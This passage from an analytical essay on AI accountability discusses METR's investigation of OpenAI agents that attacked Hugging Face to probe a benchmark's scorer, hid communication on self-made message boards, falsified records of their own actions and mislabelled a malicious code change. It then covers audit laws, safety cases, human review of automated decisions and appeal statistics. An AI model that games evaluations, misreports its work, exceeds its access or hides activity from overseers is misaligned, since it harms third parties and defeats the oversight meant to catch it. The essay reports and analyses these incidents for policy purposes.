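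Because of the wider access, Wijk and colleagues learned on their third visit that agents had falsified some records of their own actions. A report based only on OpenAI's first selection would have left this out. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such falsifications. All the ones they found were small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

#### How they inferred the motive

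The investigators concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks.

The circumstances support this. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they soon worked out how to generate the answer the scorer checked for. They hesitated to use it because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an improperly obtained answer. An agent in that position has little use for an answer key but a strong interest in the scorer.

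The agents' written reasoning points the same way. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in other agents' transcripts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. There is also some evidence from what the agents did. One leading agent hoped to find a link between Hugging Face and the benchmark's own systems, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found none. (Its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have stopped running.)

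The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any check of their transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Someone who knew only how the scoring worked would have thought the agents had nothing to gain from studying it. The investigators needed to read the agents' reasoning to learn what they believed, even though a chain of thought may leave out some of what influenced a model's behavior.

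#### How sure they were and what they could not check

Wijk and colleagues say only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer. They didn't have time to check the 100 classifications carefully, and they found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. Their conclusion seems reasonable because the circumstances and the written reasoning both support it, but the figures of 60% and 30% are rough.

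The larger weakness is that the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, most of which were far too long for people. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. The investigators' agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, they described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attacking agent had given the change a misleading label. The investigators saw no sign that their agents lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

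The investigators also couldn't experiment on the model that most of the agents in the attack ran. About 95% of them ran an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to researchers. With access to it, the investigators could have told new agents that nobody would read their transcripts and checked whether they still took an interest in Hugging Face. Without that test, they could only infer the agents' motive from records.

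The investigators had to take OpenAI's word for some facts. They could ask it for data but couldn't search its systems themselves. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, but OpenAI erased it on 6 July when it replaced the software the agents were using. OpenAI assured the investigators that they had missed no critical steps from the days before 6 July.

The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. These are the most important questions for preventing another attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to cover causes and remedies, and that METR accepts this could take weeks or months.

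#### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and they said it had not.

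The investigators also disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI did supply far more data when the investigators showed that the first set was incomplete, and it let them publish a long account of what they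 couldn't check. However, all of this depended on OpenAI's consent, and another company could have stopped after the first visit.

### Who chooses the auditor and who may publish

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, those that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

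The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill that preceded the final act, contains the detailed rules. Under this version, the developer chooses and pays its auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the crudest kind of influence, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, and every auditor would know that.

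The auditor would get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. This is mostly outside-the-box access. The text does not expressly give the auditor a right to query the model, inspect its weights or train it further, although an auditor could argue that some of this is reasonably necessary.

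Each developer must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow that framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore follow it faithfully and get a good report.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must also publish a summary and a copy of it. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the copy, but must describe and justify what it removed. The auditor must report any serious departure from the rules that it finds, but the bill has no procedure for resolving a dispute between the auditor and the developer. The state's Attorney General could sue a developer that breaks its own framework, and Latham & Watkins give the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million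 for later ones. Nobody else could sue under the bill, so a victim of an AI system's decision would have to persuade the Attorney General to act or rely on some other law.

Most such victims are outside the scope of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* anyway. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. The harm from a biased letting agent or a deleted company database is far below that threshold.

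California and New York regulate the same group of developers but do not require an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the two states' laws generally make developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. An outsider can compare a developer's published promises with its conduct, but has no right under these laws to inspect the evidence behind the promises.

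Cooley groups parts of the EU's AI Act with those disclosure laws. But the Act also gives the European Commission powers to investigate general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act set these powers to apply from 2 August 2026.

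The Commission therefore doesn't depend on an auditor the developer selected, and it can ask for more than documents. But it has to decide to act, whereas the Illinois audit happens every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A good law would probably require a yearly audit and also let a public authority send in its own experts when the audit looks too lenient.

The American federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI that nobody can enforce in court. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

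Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside it. ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see problems while staff can still fix them, and they would not have to negotiate a new visit whenever their data was incomplete. But they would work every day beside the people they were judging. Unless the terms let them publish without permission and protect them from dismissal, a company could end the arrangement when they found something serious.

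| Arrangement | What it provides | What happens if the developer refuses | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yearly compliance audit by a firm the developer hires | The Attorney General can seek civil penalties | Audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation by the Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission can impose fines | Powers set to apply from August 2026 |
| White House accord | External auditor and internal controls | No legal penalty | Signed in September 2026 |
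| Embedded evaluators | Outside examiners working inside the company | No legal penalty | Promised in September 2026 |
| METR's investigation | Answers to seven agreed questions about one incident | The investigation would not have taken place | Published in August 2026 |

### A justification written to be attacked

In some industries, the operator must state in advance why its system is safe, so that critics have something definite to challenge. This statement, called a safety case, starts with a main claim, such as "this reactor is safe to run at this site", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A critic can defeat it by refuting one claim on which the conclusion depends, or by showing that the smaller claims would not establish the main claim even if they were all true.

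Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case before it started the ExploitGym runs on 7 July. OpenAI might have claimed that the runs were safe because agents could not communicate with each other, could not reach outside companies, and would be noticed by staff if they tried. An auditor with OpenAI's internal records could have challenged the first claim without access to a model. Wijk and colleagues recount that agents had already been leaving each other messages in June, and that their activity had caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI had investigated, fixed one vulnerability and erased the old messages. The auditor's obvious question would have been what prevented agents from starting another message board, which they did within about a day.

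A safety case is worth little if nobody seriously challenges it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the document was full of errors and that the people responsible had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The project's independent adviser had approved the work without checking it properly.

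In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) discuss how developers could make the case that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer might argue that its model is too weak to cause a disaster, that its controls would stop the model, or that the model can be trusted. They suggest that regulators also consider a "risk case", in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous. That person would be responsible for finding flaws in the developer's argument, much as a second AI is in a debate. They would need to see the developer's evidence as well as its conclusions, because without the evidence they could do little more than ask questions.

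Under current arrangements, outsiders have only a narrow right to challenge a developer's claims. The European Commission can test a developer's claims about its model, and under the Illinois bill the auditor can report that a developer departed from its framework. METR's investigators could question OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour but not its planned remedies. Other people can criticise only what the developer publishes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that passing a safety audit does not make an AI system's power legitimate, because people also want to know who authorised it and how they can challenge it. The Illinois bill gives the public a limited way to raise a challenge by letting them report critical safety incidents to the state. Officials must review reports from developers, but the bill says only that they "may" review reports from the public.

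## Whether human reviewers can and should reverse the system

An auditor may prove that a letting agency's software rejects too many people with foreign surnames, but that alone won't get a flat for the musician the software rejected. Someone has to reopen his case and be able to decide it differently. Laws on automated decisions mostly give this job to a person, in the hope that they will notice what the software missed. But human reviewers often miss it too, and they sometimes reverse correct decisions.

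### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the musician appeals to the agency, and the employee who hears his appeal is the one who deployed the AI agent. If she rules for him, she admits that her own project went wrong. Abiri recommends a structurally separate internal appeal unit, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator to turn to next.

A reviewer also needs information that did not come from the system. If the agency shows her only the agent's score and letter, she has only her intuition to check them against. She should have the whole application and the musician's evidence about the studio. Abiri would also guarantee her access to material about the model when the reasoning in a case depends on it. Here that might include the landlord's instructions to the agent.

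Abiri wants short, published deadlines and says that silence should not count as a refusal. That protects the musician, who needs a home soon, but an agency could meet short deadlines by having each employee decide more appeals a day. An employee who decides 200 in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

A human reviewer must be competent to disagree with the system and have the authority to do so. According to National Law Review, once the EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, the person responsible for oversight must be able to understand and question the output, and to disregard or reverse it. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar view in a March 2025 draft. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft said that assessors need genuine authority to overrule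 an algorithm and must use that authority when warranted.

Formal authority to reverse a decision may not be enough. A reviewer who has to justify every reversal to her manager, but never her agreement with the software, will soon learn that agreeing is easier. If the agency has meanwhile let the flat to someone else, even a reviewer with full authority can no longer give it to the musician.

### When a score is already the decision

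Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on contract or consent, the person has the right to contest the decision and have a human intervene.

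Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation might hope to avoid it by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends, or by dividing the work between two companies so that neither seems to have made an automated decision.

The Court of Justice dealt with the second possibility in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline and said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. If the Court had accepted this, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

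The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court therefore based its ruling on what determines the outcome in practice rather than on who formally makes the decision.

The rule doesn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score to be covered. A bank that refuses 99% of people with poor scores without opening their files is surely covered. The answer is less clear for a bank whose staff read every file and still agree with the score 99% of the time, because they may have good reason to agree. To tell the two banks apart, a court would need to know what the staff looked at and whether they ever had evidence that could have changed their minds.

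Courts in Amsterdam reached opposite results about Uber, the ride-hailing company, partly because nobody had tested its claim of human review. In March 2021, a court heard a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud. Uber said that an "Operational Risk team" made the final decision after receiving a signal from its software. The drivers did not contest this, and under Dutch civil procedure an uncontested statement counts as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The court therefore found that the decisions were not fully automated and denied the drivers information about the algorithm.

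A month later the same court found that Uber had removed other drivers solely by automated means, and it ordered their reinstatement (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). This time Uber had not argued its side, and it called the ruling a default judgment, according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process court says*.

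The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely overturned the March ruling in April 2023. It found that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in the dismissals. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports that Uber then failed to give two of the drivers the information the court had ordered, and that a court told it to pay them 584,000 euros in penalties. A driver who hears that "our team reviewed your case" should therefore dispute it at once if there is any reason for doubt, and ask who reviewed the case and what they looked at.

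### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes its statement at length. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to track how drivers drove and how customers rated them. If the software detected suspected fraud or too low a rating, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

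The authority found that no human had reviewed the deactivations. "There was no human assessment here", according to its statement, and CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, describes a complete absence of human intervention. The decision therefore gives little guidance on how thorough a review has to be, the issue before the Court of Appeal in 2023. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions. It says Uber has since stopped both violations.

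PPC Land quotes Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, as saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." In her view, a driver's right to complain afterwards would not have been enough.

Uber rejects the decision. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the company says most suspensions are brief, a person is always involved in permanent deactivations, and drivers can appeal. This contradicts the authority's findings on a point of fact. Uber's records should settle this if they show who opened each driver's file before the account closed.

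Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out drivers the software blocked on suspicion of fraud, whom the authority's decision also covers. The small number is a better argument about the size of the fine than about whether Uber broke the law. The maximum fine was 4% of worldwide turnover, or about 1.78 billion euros, and the authority imposed a little under half of that.

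The decision is not final, because Uber has appealed and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reported no ruling as of 4 November. A ruling could take a long time, since Uber was still fighting Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024 when the authority announced this one. The case grew out of complaints by 171 French drivers, whose human rights organisation went to the French regulator in 2020. A driver whom the software blocked in 2018 waited eight years for a regulator to say that a person should have looked at the case.

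### Before the decision or after an objection

The United Kingdom has moved away from Verdier's position. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company may make significant decisions by software alone on the basis of its "legitimate interests", which is much broader than the EU's three exceptions, but it must tell people about the decision and give them a way to contest it, including review by a human. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

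Mills & Reeve warn that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal under the new British rules, because a company that gave its drivers neither proper information nor a human to appeal to would still break those rules. But a company that provided both could let its software block an account first and have a person review the block only if the driver objected.

The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the individual right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are permitted. PPC Land comments that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text.

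Review on request depends on people asking for it. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. Reviewing every decision would reach these people, but whether it would help them depends on how well the reviewers do their work.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

People sometimes follow automated advice that they would have rejected on their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced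 radiologists also fell, though less, from 82% to 46%.

Language models can mislead trained people in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received the advice unchanged and scored 84.9% on average. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3%. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases with faulty advice by about 23 percentage points.

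It is unclear whether people defer to software more than they would to a colleague. In three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). The third experiment used civil servants shortly after a national scandal over a childcare benefits algorithm, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. If the result holds generally, reviewers may have as much trouble correcting a colleague's refusal as a computer's.

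Reviewers can catch a system's errors when they have other evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in the United States where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff the wrong risk score for some calls. The staff did not know about the fault, but they followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones. They had spoken to the callers and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The study was observational, not a controlled experiment, but its finding is consistent with the requirement that reviewers have more than the system's output.

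The doctors in Pakistan also had other information, since each could read the whole case, but it did not fully protect them. One possible reason is that a language model gives an explanation with its answer, whereas a risk score leaves the reader to work one out, and a well-written explanation may discourage further checking. Neither study tested this directly.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI alone outperformed people. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so tasks where the AI alone does better are probably more common now.

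### How review can add errors

When the system is usually right and the reviewer is less accurate, reviewing more decisions can produce more wrong ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found evidence of this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which examined judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

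Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong decisions that reach her and 5% of the right ones. These figures are invented, but they describe a skilled reviewer, who is twelve times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

If the reviewer checks all 10,000 decisions, she corrects 120 of the 200 errors. She also reverses 5% of the 9,800 right decisions, which creates 490 new errors and raises the total from 200 to 570. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of mistaken reversals creates more errors than she corrects.

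If the reviewer sees only the decisions that people contest, and half of those whom the system decided wrongly object along with 5% of the others, she receives 100 wrong decisions and 490 right ones. She corrects 60 of the wrong decisions and reverses about 25 of the right ones, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 200 to about 165.

Whether review helps depends on the share of wrong decisions among those that reach the reviewer. Call this share $p$, her rate of reversing wrong decisions $r$ and her rate of reversing right ones $f$. Review reduces the number of errors if

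$$p\,r > (1-p)\,f, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{f}{r+f} = \frac{0.05}{0.65} \approx 7.7\%.$$

So at least one in 13 of the decisions she reviews must be wrong for her to do more good than harm. About one in six of the decisions that draw an objection is wrong, compared with one in 50 of all 10,000 decisions.

| Decisions that reach the reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors at the end |
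|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| All 10,000 | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| Half of the wrong ones, 5% of the right ones | 60 | 24.5 | 164.5 |
| A random 5% of all decisions | 6 | 24.5 | 218.5 |

In the last row, people object just as often when the system is right as when it is wrong, so each review does as much harm on average as it would if every decision were reviewed. The improvement comes from what objectors know. A woman who has seen her own payslip can tell that the income on file is wrong, so she is more likely to object than someone whose file is accurate.

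This advantage is easy to lose, because someone whom a lender rightly refused risks nothing by objecting and has a 5% chance of getting the loan anyway. If word spreads and 1,200 such people object instead of 490, the reviewer wrongly reverses 60 decisions, as many as she correctly reverses. A notice that names the rule and the facts behind a refusal may help people see when they have no grounds to object. The lender could also ask for a specific ground before anyone reopens the file, although applying this strictly would turn away people who were wrongly refused but can't explain why.

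Objections also come almost entirely from people whom a decision has hurt. Suppose 120 of the 200 errors favoured the applicant, such as loans to people who cannot repay, and so drew no objections. If half of the remaining 80 people object, the reviewer sees 40 wrong decisions and corrects 24 of them. She still reverses about 25 correct ones, so there is no net benefit. An operator would have to find the wrongful approvals another way, such as by checking a sample.

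A count of errors also treats them all as equally bad. If all 10,000 decisions were refusals, reviewing every one would correct 120 wrongful refusals and grant 490 loans that the lender should have refused. This would increase the number of errors, but it would reduce the total harm if a wrongful refusal does more than about four times as much harm as a bad loan. The ratio could well be higher for a driver who loses his income by mistake, but a driver whose fraud goes unpunished also harms somebody. Choosing the ratio is a value judgment, and the operator should state it openly because it determines how much review is worthwhile.

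Reviewing objections is much harder to defend on accuracy grounds if the system errs only once in 10,000 decisions. If the one person wronged has an even chance of objecting and 5% of the others object, the reviewer hears about 500 appeals. On average, she corrects 0.3 errors and adds 25. To avoid adding more errors than she corrects, she would have to wrongly reverse fewer than one in 1,600 of the correct decisions she reviews.

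An operator that uses this argument has to show that its error rate is one in 10,000, which is hard because most contested decisions have no known correct answer to check against. The system could also fail often for one group even if its average error rate is low. If most of the errors concern people whose records the lender confused with someone else's, a reviewer who hears only their appeals can do far more good than harm. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to choose carefully which decisions go to a reviewer, but a weak reason to abolish review.

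### A hearing owed for its own sake

The musician might say that he is owed a hearing whether or not hearings reduce errors. The letting agency has used its power over where he can live against him, and he wants somebody to listen to his side and answer it, even if the agency is rarely wrong.

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends part of this claim in his work on "automatic authorities", his term for systems that largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. As Abiri recounts, Lazar thinks that whoever designs or deploys such a system owes people enough reasons for a reasonable person to judge whether it governs them legitimately. Accuracy alone doesn't fulfill that duty, because someone given no reasons can't tell a correct decision from an arbitrary one.

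Abiri adds a right to a "credible second look", which consists of an accessible way to object, an impartial review and a remedy. The reviewer should respond to every substantial point and connect the facts of the case to the factors the operator has published. Abiri draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily if the decision-maker lets them have a say, treats them respectfully and neutrally, and gives them an explanation they can understand.

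Tyler's findings concern what people accept, which is different from what they are owed. Abiri uses "legitimacy" for the belief that power is rightful, which can be mistaken. In research by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), which Abiri cites, orderly legal procedure without independent courts made even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents in China. An operator could similarly use polite letters and a polished appeals website to win acceptance it doesn't deserve. Lazar's argument is less vulnerable to this problem because it concerns the reasons people have to accept a decision, and not only whether they accept it.

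People seem to want both a fair hearing and a better result from a review. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso used a choice-based conjoint analysis to study these preferences. Participants chose between review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took, and the researchers inferred from these choices how much each feature mattered. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick outcome. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest process. When they explained why, they mentioned dignity and having someone understand their situation fully, but also a better chance of winning.

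That last reason suggests what is wrong with a hearing that cannot change the outcome. Suppose the letting agency gives the musician an hour to make his case to a sympathetic employee who has no power to offer him a flat. He may feel better until he finds out. But the agency asked for his evidence after deciding to ignore it, which is arguably more insulting than sending no reply. The appeal also took time he could have used to look for another flat.

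Abiri largely agrees, and warns that appeals that never change anything teach people to see the process as a performance. One of Abiri's examples is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The board has improved transparency, but it depends on Meta to provide data and act on its findings. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable and letting an agency blame the human who was supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

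A hearing therefore needs the power to change the result, but it does not need to reduce errors on average. A tribunal that hears 500 hopeless appeals to find one good one may still be worth its cost, because everyone who appealed got a genuine answer to their objection. Wrongful reversals are harder to excuse. If the reviewer gives the musician a flat that the agency had rightly promised to a better-qualified tenant, that tenant loses the flat without a hearing.

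A reviewer can limit this harm and still hear everyone by requiring specific evidence before reversing a decision. Suppose this requirement lowers the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses from 60% to 40%, and the share of right ones from 5% to 0.5%. In the first example, about 162 errors remain, slightly fewer than before. For the system that errs once in 10,000, the expected number of remaining errors falls from 26 to about 3.3. That is still more than one, but hearing 500 people now adds far fewer errors. The requirement hurts people who have a good case but no documents, so the reviewer should also be able to demand records from the operator on their behalf.

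A very accurate system and a sham appeals process would both produce few reversals, so an outsider can't tell from that number which one they are looking at. An auditor could test the reviewers by secretly adding some appeals against decisions known to be wrong. If the reviewers reverse most of these decisions, the low number of reversals probably means that the system is accurate. If they uphold them, people who appeal aren't getting a real review.

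## From one successful challenge to correcting the system

Suppose the reviewer reverses the musician's rejection and he gets a flat. The letting agency's software hasn't changed, so it may turn down the next applicant with a foreign surname for the same reason. She would have to discover the fault herself, and she may never appeal. This is how Australia's robo-debt scheme continued for years while individual recipients won their cases.

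An operator can let a fault persist without meaning any harm. The employee who hears an appeal handles one case, and nobody asks her to look for others like it. The operator may also save money by not looking. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 treatments that cost $1,000 each. If 115 patients appeal and all of them win, the insurer pays $115,000 late and keeps $885,000. It would lose money by finding the other 885 patients and paying for their treatment, unless a regulator might fine it for not doing so or the untreated patients would need more expensive care later.

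### How often people appeal, and how often they win

The figure of 115 in 1,000 comes from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American health insurance scheme for older people. Its insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses data that insurers must report to the government. In 2024, the insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those appealed, in full or in part. Insurers use AI for some of this work, but the figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from the rest.

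It is tempting to conclude that four in five refusals were wrong. But nobody reviewed the 88.5% that went unappealed. If $u$ is the share of wrong decisions among those, and every appeal reached the right result, then

$$\text{error rate} = 0.115 \times 0.807 + 0.885 \times u.$$

The appeal figures are consistent with any error rate from about 9%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

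The true value of $u$ is probably below 80.7%, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. But it could still be high, because some patients with strong cases are too ill or too discouraged to appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document, in which case the refusal may have been correct given what was in the file. To estimate $u$, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of unappealed refusals.

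KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) adds figures for 2025 from the largest insurers.

| Programme | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | No figure | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | No figure | 47% |
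| Affordable Care Act marketplace, largest insurers, 2025 | No figure | 43% |

The drop from 80.7% to 67% may not be real, because the later figure covers only non-urgent requests to six insurers. Among those six, the rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to over 90% at Centene. The gap between programmes may be partly because a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, but not in the other two private programmes. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this automatic review makes insurers consider first appeals more carefully. If so, it also helps people whose cases never reach the independent reviewer.

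Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, is now trying AI for prior authorization too. The WISeR programme began on 1 January 2026 in six states and covers selected services, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulator implants. It is too new to appear in KFF's appeal counts, and the latest comparable figures for traditional Medicare are from 2022. Anyone judging WISeR by its appeals will need to know how many people appealed, how many won, and how the contractors are paid. If contractors earned a share of the spending they prevented, they would profit from every wrong refusal that nobody contested, an incentive they would not have under a flat fee per review.

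### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to decide who had committed benefit fraud. The agency also used it to search six years of earlier claims, and accused some people over benefits dating back to 2007. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the state acknowledged that 93% of the findings made without human review were wrong. When the suit was settled, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings issued up to August 2015 were false, and it was still checking the rest.

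The 93% therefore applies only to the unreviewed findings. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found a 92% error rate in February 2016, and that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. The two numbers add up to 100, so the 92% looks like a reversal rate among people who appealed rather than an error rate. It is close to the rate for unreviewed findings, but nobody could have known that from the appeals alone.

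Many of the accused never got a chance to appeal. In April 2016 the auditor found that the agency had not given proper notice in 2014, which kept people from appealing in time. The automatic findings had been going out for months before most outsiders could see a pattern. The first of these two audits came more than two years after the program started.

The earlier settlement did cover people beyond those who sued. InsuranceNewsNet reports an estimate that more than 35,000 people would be entitled to have their fraud findings reversed, many with refunds. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* describes the repayments and quotes Democratic legislators as saying that families had lost homes or gone bankrupt because of the accusations. Refunding the money taken doesn't make up for losses like these.

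Grant Bauserman and two others had sued for violation of their due process rights. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could seek money from the state. The ruling lets people do the same for most violations of the state constitution, according to *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* by the ACLU of Michigan, which filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. Three months after the ruling, the state agreed to pay $20 million. Final approval took another 15 months, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

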